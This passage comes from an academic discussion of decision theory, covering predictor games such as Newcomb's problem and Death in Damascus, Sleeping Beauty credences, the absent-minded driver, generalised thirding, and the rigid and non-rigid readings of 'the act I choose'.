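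- (1/4)M is greater than (3/4)b, that is, when b is below M/3, if she is a halfer;
- (1/3)M is greater than (2/3)b, that is, when b is below M/2, if she is a thirder.

The thirder's answer matches the policy the agent would have chosen before the game. A player who takes one box finds the prize with probability 0.75, so she expects 0.75M. A player who takes both expects 0.25M + b. One-boxing is therefore the better policy when b is below M/2. If M is $1,000,000 and b is $400,000, one-boxing brings $750,000 on average and two-boxing brings $650,000, but a halfer who follows CDT takes both boxes.

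Thirding agrees with the best policy even when the figure is not 0.75. If the predictor simulates a share 2R − 1 of players and guesses about the others, its reliability is R. A thirder who follows CDT then takes one box when b is below (2R − 1)M, which is also when one-boxing is the better policy. With the usual prizes, R must exceed 0.5005, the same threshold that EDT gives when the predictor simulates no one. For a halfer, the threshold is about 0.501.

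Cooper and colleagues use "best policy" in an evidential sense. They ask how well players who follow a policy can expect to do, whatever connects the policy to the forecast. A causal decision theorist who plans ahead may rank policies differently. If the predictor based its forecast on the player's DNA at birth, no commitment she made as an adult could influence that forecast, and CDT would recommend committing to two boxes.

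The halfer's answer also depends on why the predictor errs. Neal mentions an accurate simulation whose result a careless assistant sometimes gets wrong when filling the boxes. Suppose the assistant errs a quarter of the time. R is again 0.75, but there is now always exactly one simulation, so halfers and thirders agree that the agent should be 1/2 confident that she is it. If she is, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75, which is worth M/2. CDT then recommends one box to both halfers and thirders when b is below M/2. A thirder makes the same choice here as in the earlier case, although her credence that she is the simulation rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A halfer would choose differently in the two cases if b lay between M/3 and M/2.

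### Why thirding suits CDT

A theorem of Conitzer's explains the thirder's success. He calls a game *additive* if each decision contributes its own amount to the total payoff, whatever the agent does on other occasions, and no decision affects how often she wakes or what she knows later. In additive games, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected total payoff, as calculated in advance, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. The coin-tossing predictor's game is additive because the original's act decides whether the player gets b and the simulation's act decides whether she gets M.

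His example against the halfer uses Beauty's coin. Each time she wakes, she presses either Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. A halfer thinks heads and tails are equally likely, so she expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, and presses Left. But Beauty wakes twice after tails, so Right would pay twice. In advance, the policy of pressing Right is therefore worth 2, and the policy of pressing Left only 1.5. The thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3, which makes up for CDT counting only one awakening at a time.

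An agent who follows EDT already counts her other awakenings, because her present act is evidence of what she does in them. If she is also a thirder, she counts them twice. These are the largest values of b for which each combination recommends one box in the coin-tossing predictor's game.

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | M/3 | M/2 |
| EDT | M/2 | 2M/3 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing both match the best policy here, so payoffs alone support thirding only for someone who already accepts CDT. But EDT with halfing does not always match the best policy. Conitzer describes an additive game in which Beauty may wake with either of two different but symmetrical kinds of experience. Pressing a button after one kind is strong evidence that she presses the same button after the other, which leads a halfer who follows EDT to the worse policy.

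### The absent-minded driver

Conitzer's theorem doesn't cover games in which the agent's acts interact, but an earlier result covers those too. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied agents who forget what they have done. Their main example is a man driving home from a bar.

The driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Let q be the probability that he continues at an intersection, with a fresh random draw each time. In the bar, he values this policy at

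4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

which is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. No policy without randomising does better than 1.

When the driver reaches an intersection, he needs a credence that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein set this credence by long-run frequency, which is thirding applied to the driver. Over many trips, he reaches the first intersection every time and the second on a fraction q of trips, so his credence should be 1/(1 + q), or 0.6 if he follows the best plan.

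Suppose he reconsiders his plan at the intersection, assuming that he will use the same q at the other intersection. If he is 0.6 confident that he is at the first, q = 1/3 looks best. He has learned only what he expected to learn and his preferences have not changed, yet he wants to abandon the plan. The only plan he would not want to change in this way is q = 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 in advance.

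Piccione and Rubinstein found that the conflict disappears if the driver reconsiders only the present choice and assumes that he would still follow the plan at the other intersection. Exiting now is worth 4 if this is the second intersection and nothing if it is the first, so its expected value is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if this is the second. If it is the first, he will exit at the next with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, so continuing is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. The expected value of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

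They proved more generally that in any decision problem with imperfect recall, a policy that is best in advance also passes this test at each point of decision. The test is causal because it holds choices elsewhere fixed, so the best policy is ratifiable in the sense used for Death in Damascus.

The proof depends on the thirder's beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider beliefs that correspond to halfing. Under these, the driver should be 2/3 confident that he is at the first intersection. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would abandon his plan. They also show how to take money from someone with such beliefs. In a problem structured like Sleeping Beauty, a halfer will accept a bet that pays her $1.10 after heads and costs her $1 after tails. If the researchers offer it at every awakening, she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2.

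Even so, they had no firm view on which beliefs are right, or on whether the driver should hold his other choice fixed. They also raised the possibility that he should not maximise expected utility here at all, because the state "I am at the second intersection" depends on what he does. He can be there only if he continued at the first. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road are different but not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one can and should describe decision problems so that the agent never confuses two points of decision on the same path. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, told their critics that they had set out to expose problems in the usual model of imperfect recall.

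### Generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues call the long-run-frequency rule *generalised thirding*. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent can expect to be in position s, given her policy. Then

Cr(I am in position s) = N(s) / (the sum of N over all positions)

For Beauty, N is 1/2 for each of the three awakenings, so each gets credence 1/3. For the driver, N is 1 at the first intersection and q at the second.

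The driver shows why this rule fits with CDT. Suppose he raises q slightly. The advance value 4q − 3q² then changes at the rate 4 − 6q. He could also find this rate by taking each intersection in turn, working out how much a change there alone would matter, and adding up the results weighted by how often he gets there. CDT with generalised thirding does exactly this sum, except that dividing by the total of N turns the weights into credences. At an intersection, continuing is better than exiting by

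(4 − 6q)/(1 + q)

The denominator is always positive, so continuing looks better exactly when raising q would improve the policy. At q = 2/3 the advance value peaks, so its rate of change is zero and the two acts are equally good.

The general theorem is that CDT with generalised thirding permits a policy if and only if no small shift towards any act would improve the advance value to first order. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states the same result in terms of optimisation, where such policies are called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. A best policy always meets the condition, but so do local maxima and even some local minima, where the rate of change is also zero.

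In practice an agent may have to settle for one of these. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) states that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a given value or every policy falls short of it by a small margin, so no efficient general method is known. Methods that improve a policy step by step are well suited to finding one that CDT permits. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that at least one such policy always exists, including in games with several players. In the same paper's example of a policy that CDT rejects, a driver who always exits can only be at the first intersection, and he can see that if he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get home.

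### Predictors that may not run simulations

These results apply when every other decider is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the results extend to predictors and similar reasoners of any kind. In their framework, a *dependence function* F describes how parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. If she takes one box with probability q, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p = F(q). For a predictor of reliability R, p = (1 − R) + (2R − 1)q. F specifies only how p varies with q, not whether the predictor uses a simulation, a brain scan or a questionnaire.

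Some dependence functions can be modelled exactly by simulations. The predictor draws a fixed number of acts independently from the agent's policy and applies a rule, which may involve chance, to the acts drawn. Cooper and colleagues prove that such a model exists if and only if F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. Each term then represents a combination of sampled acts. When there are two acts, the condition is that F is either constant or a polynomial that stays strictly between 0 and 1 whenever q does.

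The function 4q(1 − q) fails the test. It is 0 when q is 0, so the rule must forecast two-boxing if every sampled act is two-boxing. It is 1 when q is one half, so the predictor must then be certain to forecast one-boxing. But when q is one half, any finite sample has some chance of containing only two-boxing, so no rule can meet both requirements.

If F is continuous but has no exact model, simulations can still approximate it as closely as one likes. The predictor samples the agent's policy many times and applies F to the observed frequency. CDT with generalised thirding permits the best policies in each approximate problem, and these approach the best policies in the real problem as the number of samples grows. This convergence alone doesn't single out the best policy, because by adding small ripples to the approximations, Cooper and colleagues can make almost any policy the limit of policies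 that CDT permits. The best policy differs from the others in that CDT permits policies that approach it whichever approximations one chooses.

Another method requires F to be differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined rate of change. Its simulations need to match F only for small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough for applying CDT, because the agent only has to check whether she would do better to change her present act and never has to compare distant policies.

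*Generalised generalised thirding* (GGT) does not assume any simulations. It assigns each dependent part of the world a weight that reflects how strongly that part responds to changes in the agent's policy. Her credence that she is a given part is proportional to its weight multiplied by the expected number of times it occurs. GGT also translates each act into what it does at that part. If she is the predictor, "taking one box" may produce a forecast of one-boxing with some probability below 1. For the 75% predictor, one acceptable choice of weights and translations gives her credence 1/2 that she is the predictor, and translates one-boxing into a 0.75 chance of filling the box and two-boxing into a 0.25 chance. These beliefs are the same as in the careless assistant case, but the agent can now hold them without thinking that any assistant or simulation exists.

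With GGT, CDT permits a policy exactly when no small shift in it would improve the advance value to a first approximation, which is the same condition as before. CDT therefore permits every best policy, provided F is differentiable.

### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues illustrate all of this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate with her sister or testify against her ("defect"). Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming memories, and decides twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The payoffs to Dorothea, who cares only about herself, are:

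| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability q, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability

F(q) = 1/6 + 2q² − (4/3)q³

This probability rises from 1/6 when q is 0 to 5/6 when q is 1. Theodora could reproduce it exactly by running three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, seeing what most of them do, and doing the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. Two awakenings with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas, in addition to the real one. Under generalised thirding, Dorothea is therefore 1/7 confident that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 confident that she is one of Theodora's simulations.

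If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Cooperating then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. For Dorothea to benefit, Theodora must also cooperate at the other awakening, with probability F(q), and the benefit is then 3. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting by

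(6/7) × 3 × (4/3)q(1 − q)F(q) − (1/7) × 2

CDT permits three policies: never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08 when judged in advance; cooperating with probability about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The third is the best of all policies and the second is the worst. CDT permits the second only because the two acts are equally good at that probability.

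Deliberation would move Dorothea away from the middle policy, q = 0.36. If q starts slightly below that value, it would fall to 0, and if it starts slightly above, it would rise to 0.88. Never cooperating (q = 0) is also stable, so she needs something like Arntzenius's rule to exclude it.

In a second version of the story, F contains a square root, so no finite set of simulations models it exactly. Dorothea may have taken a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability √(0.8q + 0.1). GGT permits the best policy, which is to cooperate with certainty. With the weights Cooper and colleagues choose, Dorothea has credence 1/6 that she is Dorothea.

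### Where the approach fails

No choice of weights helps if F is discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor that poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent who expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If she is the real agent, she expects to gain 1 by drinking. If she is the predictor's copy, her act makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink, whatever the bottle contains. Under CDT, she should therefore drink unless she gives zero credence to being the real agent.

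They prove that the problem arises not just for GGT but for any theory of self-locating credence that meets two modest conditions. First, the theory must give some credence to being an exact copy of the agent that has a chance of existing, and treat acts there as having their normal effect. Second, it must give no credence to being in a position that has no chance of occurring. One may doubt that any real predictor could distinguish a policy of never drinking from one of drinking with probability one in a trillion. Arntzenius made a similar reply about predictors whose payments jump at certainty. If F is very steep but continuous, the theorems apply again.

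The approach also assumes that the agent and everything that depends on her randomise independently. In the earlier example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and puts $3 in whichever box he predicts the buyer will not take. Suppose he predicts by simulating her. If the buyer and her simulation can toss separate coins, her best policy is to pick a box at random, and CDT with generalised thirding permits this. If their coins always land the same way, every purchase loses her $1, and her best policy is to buy nothing. But a buyer who expects to buy nothing also expects her simulation to buy nothing, and the seller then puts the $3 in a box at random. Each box is therefore worth $1.50 to her, so under CDT she should buy one.

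This limit is awkward for predictors meant to be nearly perfect, because a predictor that foresees how the agent's coin will land satisfies the assumption only if she chooses without randomising.

### Whether such credences are beliefs

When the predictor actually tosses a coin and simulates the player on tails, the agent has a reason to assign credence 1/3 to being a simulation. A third of all deciders in such games are simulations, and she has no evidence about which kind she is. Halfers reject this argument, but it is about whether she is a simulation, not about the consequences of having that credence.

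Dorothea's case is different because nothing in her story suggests that Theodora runs simulations. Even if matching behaviour were sometimes a reason to identify with a prediction, Theodora is a person with her own memories and experiences, and Dorothea can tell which of the two she is. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow an agent to give credence to positions in which she would observe something different from what she does observe. They point out that otherwise twins with differently coloured shoes could rule out being each other, and CDT would no longer permit the best policy. This is a good reason to want such credences, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate, since a twin who can see that her shoes are red has excellent evidence that she is not the twin in blue shoes.

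The credences are also far from unique. One can always add a simulation whose act the predictor ignores, which raises the agent's credence that she is simulated without changing the policies that CDT permits. In the second version of the twins' story, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/3 in a model with one simulation for each decider, 1/6 with the GGT weights mentioned above, and 1 in 2,001 if Theodora takes 1,000 samples at each awakening. All three support cooperating. If these numbers were estimates of a fact about Dorothea, at most one could be right, and she would want evidence to decide between them. Nothing in her situation could provide that evidence, but she doesn't need it to choose a policy.

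The approach's credences are not simply wishful. Cooper and colleagues require that they not vary with the agent's utilities, so she cannot raise her credence in a hypothesis on the grounds that it is pleasant. They also aim to find beliefs that would justify a good policy, and not just a way to arrive at one. The beliefs correctly capture how the outcome would respond, on the evidence, to a small change in her policy. But EDT also takes such dependence into account, and it does not require Dorothea to doubt who she is.

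Conitzer gives a more general warning against judging credences by how much an agent earns by acting on them. In his game *Three Awakenings*, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if all three times. Suppose she is sure that she acts the same way on the other two days. Then pressing Right today gains her $100 whether she presses Left or Right on those days. So under CDT she presses Right every day and gets $100 instead of $200, whatever she believes about what day it is.

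He then adds a biased coin. Beauty plays Three Awakenings with probability 0.99, and otherwise she gets $100 for each press of Left. She wakes three times in either case, so halfers and thirders agree that she should be 0.99 confident that she is in Three Awakenings. If she is, she presses Right and expects $99 overall. If she mistakenly reverses the two probabilities, she presses Left and expects $201. She earns about twice as much with the reversed credence, though nobody would call it correct.

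The example assumes that Beauty chooses the same act every day. If she could randomise separately each morning, CDT with thirding would permit her to press Right with probability about 0.15 in Three Awakenings, which is worth about $221. But it would still permit pressing Right every day, so a Beauty with accurate credences could end up with less than one whose credences are badly mistaken.

Conitzer concludes that his theorem about additive games gives some support to thirding but does not settle the debate. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise expected payoff by her current beliefs, whether or not this agrees with a plan she might have made on Sunday. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes already says something similar about the plan to take one box. She has no reason to give up well-supported beliefs about who she is to recover a policy that, in her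 view, was attractive only because following it would be good news.

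## Rigid and non-rigid readings of "the act I choose"

An agent who trusts a predictor may be 0.9 confident that it foresaw the act she will choose, but only 0.5 confident that it foresaw one-boxing and 0.5 that it foresaw two-boxing. These credences are consistent because she does not yet know which act "the act I choose" refers to. The phrase is also ambiguous when she supposes that she acts differently, since it may refer either to the supposed act or to her actual one. An agent who confuses the two readings can arrive at EDT's figures by what looks like a causal calculation.

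### How context fixes reference

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "today", whose reference depends on the context of use. In the philosopher David Kaplan's theory, "I" refers to the speaker and "now" to the time of speaking. (An agent who may be the predictor's simulation therefore doesn't know whom her own "I" refers to.) Once the context fixes an indexical's reference, the indexical is rigid, meaning it keeps that reference even when we suppose that things had gone differently.

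Descriptions can be rigid or non-rigid. Suppose that Ann won a race. "The winner" is normally non-rigid, because if Bob had beaten Ann, the winner would have been Bob. "The actual winner" is rigid, because it refers to Ann even when we are describing what would have happened if Bob had beaten her.

Robert Stalnaker's 1978 paper "Assertion" introduced a table for tracking both kinds of dependence. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, illustrates it with a family trip to a flea market. Fusco points to a picture of the actor Alec Baldwin impersonating Donald Trump and says, "He makes me smile." Her uncle thinks the picture shows Trump himself and that she supports him. Her cousin recognises Baldwin and thinks she enjoys the impersonation. Her grandfather thinks it shows Juan Trippe, an aviation pioneer she has no feelings about.

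Each relative has a different view of what the world is like. Suppose Trump makes her smile only in the uncle's world, Baldwin only in the cousin's, and Trippe in none of them. In the table below, the row determines whom "he" refers to, and the column determines whether that person makes her smile.

| | Uncle's world | Cousin's world | Grandfather's world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle's world ("he" is Trump) | True | False | False |
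| Cousin's world ("he" is Baldwin) | False | True | False |
| Grandfather's world ("he" is Trippe) | False | False | False |

Each row is a proposition the sentence might express. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows whether the sentence would be true in each world if she spoke it there. According to Stalnaker, a listener who trusts her but doesn't know whom the picture shows should use the diagonal. He should rule out the grandfather's world and keep the other two. Diagonalising a sentence replaces every row with the diagonal, so that the sentence expresses the same proposition whichever world is actual.

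### Descriptions in a decision table

Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, argues that credences are *opaque*, meaning that they depend on how one picks out the things they are about. Tom may be confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubt that Eric Blair is one, if he doesn't know that they are the same man. Mahtani holds that the acts, states and outcomes in a decision table all stand in opaque contexts. Replacing one description with another of the same thing may therefore change a credence or a value, and with it the recommended act.

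Mahtani applies this to a finite version of the two-envelope paradox. You have two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. Should you switch? Call the amount in your envelope M. The other envelope is equally likely to hold 2M or half of M, so switching seems to be worth

0.5 × 2M + 0.5 × 0.5M = 1.25M

This is more than the M you get by sticking. But if you start with the amount in the other envelope, the same reasoning favours sticking.

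Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. If yours holds the smaller amount, M is $10 and switching gets you $20. If yours holds the larger amount, M is $20 and switching gets you $10. Sticking and switching therefore both have an expected value of $15. The faulty calculation treats M as the same amount in both cases, although "the amount in my envelope" refers to a different amount in each.

Mahtani's remedy, which refines an idea of the philosopher Terry Horgan's, restricts how tables may describe outcomes. As Fusco quotes it, one should describe each outcome so that the agent's expectation of its value is the same under every state. M fails this test, because you should expect it to be smaller if you have the lesser envelope. The amount in the lesser envelope, x, passes, because which envelope you picked is no evidence about it. When the table uses x, sticking and switching both have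 an expected value of 1.5x.

Fusco reaches the same result without restricting the descriptions. On her view, rational credence in a sentence attaches to its diagonal, and so does its value. Writing † for diagonalisation, she replaces the usual formula for expected utility with

EU(A) = the sum, over all states E, of Cr(†E) × Val(†(A & E))

"I get the envelope I actually have" is then worth x in the state where you have the lesser envelope and 2x in the state where you have the greater. The average is 1.5x, which is also the average for "I get the envelope I don't actually have".

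Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, doubts that you are unsure what "the envelope I actually have" refers to. It refers to the envelope in your hand, and not knowing how much money is in it is like not knowing how much it weighs. Likewise, Tom may know that one of the two names he uses refers to the famous author and the other to the customer in the café, but not realise that they are the same man. Mahtani seems right about the envelopes. Her restriction also has the advantage of not treating the person choosing as ignorant about language.

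However, Fusco points out that a ban on descriptions whose reference the agent doesn't know would stop Sleeping Beauty from thinking about "today", since she doesn't know which day it is when she wakes. Fusco uses the diagonal to explain how Beauty could learn something on waking that lowers her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. The diagonal of "I am awake today" is true in three of the four combinations of coin and day, and false in the fourth, heads and Tuesday, when Beauty is asleep. If she gives the four combinations equal credence and then learns this diagonal, her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

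Without the diagonal, she would have to update on whatever proposition the sentence expresses on the day she says it. On Tuesday, the sentence expresses the proposition that she wakes on Tuesday, which happens only after tails. She would then have to be certain of tails, even though she can't tell that it is Tuesday.

Mahtani asks how Beauty could have had any credence in this diagonal on Sunday, since it is unclear how she could then think about the later assertion except as one made on Monday. Her starting credences raise a related difficulty, because on Sunday she is certain that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday, so she has not yet spread her credence over the four combinations. A halfer can accept that Beauty should learn diagonals but deny that she should ever have given each combination a credence of 1/4. The diagonal explains what the thirder thinks Beauty learns, but it does not show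 that the thirder is right.

### Two readings of a correct prediction

The same definitions apply to the sentence "The predictor predicted the act I choose". Neither Mahtani nor Fusco makes the following claims about it, but the claims can be inferred from what they say about other sentences.

On the *non-rigid* reading, the sentence is true in a world if the prediction in that world matches the agent's act in that world. On the *rigid* reading, "the act I choose" means "the act I actually choose". If she in fact takes one box, the sentence then expresses the proposition that the predictor forecast one-boxing, and if she takes two, the proposition that the predictor forecast two-boxing.

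Let q again be her credence that she will take one box. The last two columns concern what would have been true if she had done the other act. They hold the prediction fixed, as causal decision theorists do when they suppose a different act.

| Act she does | Prediction | Credence | Either reading, as things are | Non-rigid, supposing the other act | Rigid, supposing the other act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
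| One box | One box | qR | True | False | True |
| One box | Two boxes | q(1 − R) | False | True | False |
| Two boxes | One box | (1 − q)(1 − R) | False | True | False |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | (1 − q)R | True | False | True |

As things are, the two readings are true in the same two rows, so her credence in each is qR + (1 − q)R = R, whatever q is. But when she supposes that she does the other act, only the non-rigid reading changes truth value. In Fusco's terms, the readings have the same diagonal and differ elsewhere in the table.

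Proper names can behave like the rigid phrase. Mahtani discusses the name "Lucky", which stands for whoever will in fact win a prize. We can be certain that Lucky wins before we know who Lucky is. But if Lucky is Alice, "Lucky wins" is true in exactly the possibilities where Alice wins, and there are many where she doesn't. An agent facing a perfect predictor is in the same position. She is certain that it predicted the act she actually chooses. If that act is one-boxing, this is the same proposition as "it predicted one-boxing", which she may doubt when it is described that way.

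This is a case of opacity. Let R be 0.9 and q be 0.7, so that her credence in a prediction of one-boxing is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. If she will in fact take one box, "the act I actually choose" and "one-boxing" refer to the same act. She is 0.9 confident that the predictor forecast the act she actually chooses, but only 0.66 confident that it forecast one-boxing. These credences are consistent because she does not know that the two phrases refer to the same act.

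Mahtani's complaint about the envelopes has less force here. A person can hold an envelope and say "this one", but an agent who is still deliberating can't point to the act she will choose. She understands the phrase "the act I choose" but doesn't know which act it refers to. The diagonal therefore seems better suited to predictor games than to the paradox Fusco introduced it for.

### Opaque credences without the diagonal

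Guise Russellians deny that belief is opaque. On their view, if Tom believes that Orwell is a writer, he thereby believes that Blair is one, though he may think of the man under a different guise. Mahtani argues that every way of extending this view to credence either brings opacity back or faces serious problems.

List (2023), in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*, accepts opacity and changes what counts as a possible world. The method starts with a set of sentences, each of which has a negation, and asks which combinations are *tenable* for the agent. Roughly, these are the combinations that she can't show to be inconsistent. Four conditions apply:

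- No tenable set contains both a sentence and its negation.
- Every subset of a tenable set is tenable.
- The empty set is tenable.
- Every tenable set can grow into a larger tenable set that settles every sentence one way or the other.

List's worlds are the tenable sets that settle every sentence. For Tom, some of them contain both "Orwell is a writer" and "Blair is not a writer". His credences are ordinary probabilities over these worlds, so he can give the two sentences different credences without breaking the laws of probability.

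In a predictor game, this method yields the same credences as the diagonal. The tenable worlds correspond to the four rows of the table, and the rigid sentence "the predictor predicted the act I actually choose" belongs to the two in which act and prediction match. Its credence is R. The non-rigid sentence belongs to the same two worlds, so in List's framework both readings express the same proposition. That is enough to describe what the agent believes, but not what would have been true if she had acted otherwise, because the two readings can then differ in truth value. A causal decision theorist who used List's worlds would have to add something like Stalnaker's second dimension.

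Mahtani raises two questions about List's framework. First, each sentence in its language must have a single content, so the language can't be a natural one, where context helps to determine what people say. Second, if an agent's whims may decide which sets are tenable, it is unclear what rationality requires of her. In response to a similar worry, List says we can still compare agents by asking whether one treats as tenable everything that the other does. This lets us rank agents by how much they rule out, but it does not tell an agent what she ought to rule out.

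### "The prediction is right" as a state

Because the credence that the prediction is right is fixed at R, it is tempting to use it as a state in a decision table. For Newcomb's problem, the table would be:

| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

With R at 0.9, this table gives the same expected values as EDT, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, but the weights are unconditional credences, as in CDT's formula. Neither act dominates, so the usual argument for taking both boxes no longer seems to apply.

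The states in this table are evidentially independent of the agent's acts, but not causally independent of them. Her act is no evidence about whether the prediction is right, since her credence that it is right is R given either act. But her act does affect whether it is right. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking two makes it wrong. "The prediction is right" is therefore unsuitable as a causal state, for the same reason that "I will pass" is unsuitable for the student deciding whether to study.

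Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* gives the rule that a causal decision theorist needs. If an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, supposing that she does one of them leaves her credence in that state unchanged. The rule covers what the predictor forecast, so her credence in a forecast of one-boxing stays at p, but it does not cover whether the forecast is right. Her credence that the forecast is right should be p if she supposes that she takes one box and 1 − p if she supposes that she takes two.

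When q is 0.9, p is 0.82. With these credences, one-boxing is worth 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.18 × $1,000 + 0.82 × $1,001,000 = $821,000, so two-boxing is again worth the familiar $1,000 more.

Reading "the prediction is right" rigidly does not repair the original table, because it makes some of the entries wrong. On this reading, the state is that the predictor forecast the act she actually chooses. She can't influence whether this state holds, and her credence in it is still R. But the state does not determine what two-boxing would bring. If she will in fact take one box and the predictor forecast this, taking two boxes instead would bring her $1,001,000, not the $1,000 in the table. If she will in fact take two boxes and the predictor forecast that, taking two brings her $1,000. She therefore has to divide the state further according to which act the predictor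 forecast, which returns her to the two causal hypotheses, with p as the weight.

The faulty argument therefore uses the non-rigid reading for its payoffs and the rigid reading for causal independence. The switch is hard to notice because the weight R is correct on both readings. Mahtani's restriction on outcomes would not rule out the switch, since every outcome in the table is a definite sum of money.

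Fusco's diagonal formula would not reveal the problem either. If E is "the prediction is right", Cr(†E) is R on both readings, and the value of †(two boxes & E) is $1,000 on both. The formula then gives EDT's figures even if the agent insists on the rigid reading, because diagonalising removes the only difference between the readings. Fusco describes the diagonal as a way to set counterfactual information aside. That suits someone who wants to know how confident to be, but a causal decision theorist also needs the counterfactual information to compare acts. She can still use the formula if she restricts it to states that her acts do not influence, such as the contents of the box.

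Wolpert and Benford come close to this diagnosis when they trace the dispute to conflicting assumptions about probability. But a causal decision theorist doesn't have to assume that the act and the prediction are probabilistically independent. She can agree with a one-boxer about all the probabilities and add only that her act has no influence on the prediction.

Someone may also reject the causal way of supposing. Fourny and colleagues do so when they assume that the forecast would have been correct whatever the player chose. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) explains this assumption using possible worlds. When a one-boxer says that the opaque box would have been empty if she had taken both boxes, she means that it is empty in the closest world where she takes both. A common cause can produce this kind of dependence.

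This one-boxer can accept the table with right and wrong predictions, because she keeps the non-rigid sentence true when she supposes that she acts differently. She and the two-boxer disagree about which suppositions matter for choice. The distinction between the readings doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does show that her table isn't neutral. Anyone who uses R as the weight for both acts has already decided to hold the prediction's accuracy fixed and let the prediction itself vary.

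### "The other city"

The rigid reading has a more surprising consequence in Death in Damascus, where the man survives if he goes to the city Death is not in. Suppose survival is worth 100 and the journey to Aleppo carries no penalty. Suppose also that he uses "the other city" to mean the city he does not actually go to. He is R confident that Death is in the city he does go to, so he is R confident that the other city would save him.

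This credence does not depend on q, his credence that he will stay in Damascus, though his credences about each city by name do. With R at 0.9:

| q (he will stay) | Damascus would save him | Aleppo would save him | The other city would save him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.9 |

In the middle row, he thinks each city is equally likely to save him but is still 0.9 confident that he will go to the wrong one. Fusco describes the limiting case of a perfect predictor. Whichever city the traveller picks, he will be certain on arrival that he did worse than he otherwise would have.

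He can't choose where to go under the description "the other city." If he could, going to the other city would be worth 90, going to the city he actually goes to would be worth 10, and he could apparently escape by choosing the option worth 90.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) explains why what counts as an option depends on how it is described. Suppose you have two berries, a blueberry and a poisonous tutsan berry, and can't tell which is which. You can eat the blueberry in the sense that one of the decisions open to you would lead to your eating it. But "eat the blueberry" should not appear in your decision table, because it would come out as an excellent choice, since it rules out poisoning, and a theory that recommended it would be of no use to you.

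Schwarz considers two tests that might exclude such options. The first requires the agent to be certain that she can do the act. Eating the blueberry passes, because you know that one of your available decisions would bring it about. The second test, which he calls Deliberational Certainty, requires that the agent could, just by deciding, rationally become certain that she will do the act. Eating the blueberry fails this test, because you can't learn which berry is which by making a decision.

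Going to the other city, meaning the one the man does not actually go to, gets the same results. He knows that he can go to either city, so he knows that he can go to whichever one "the other city" refers to. But he could not become certain, by deciding, that he is going to the other city. If he decides on Aleppo and becomes certain that he will go there, he also becomes certain that "the other city" refers to Damascus.

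His position is worse than that of the person with the berries. A botanist could tell her which berry is safe, and "eat the blueberry" would then describe something she could decide to do. Nobody can help the man by correctly telling him which city is the other one, because if he hears that it is Aleppo and then goes there, what he heard was false. A friend who knows where Death is waiting can help him by naming the safe city, but this gives him new evidence about Death, not just a better description of his options.

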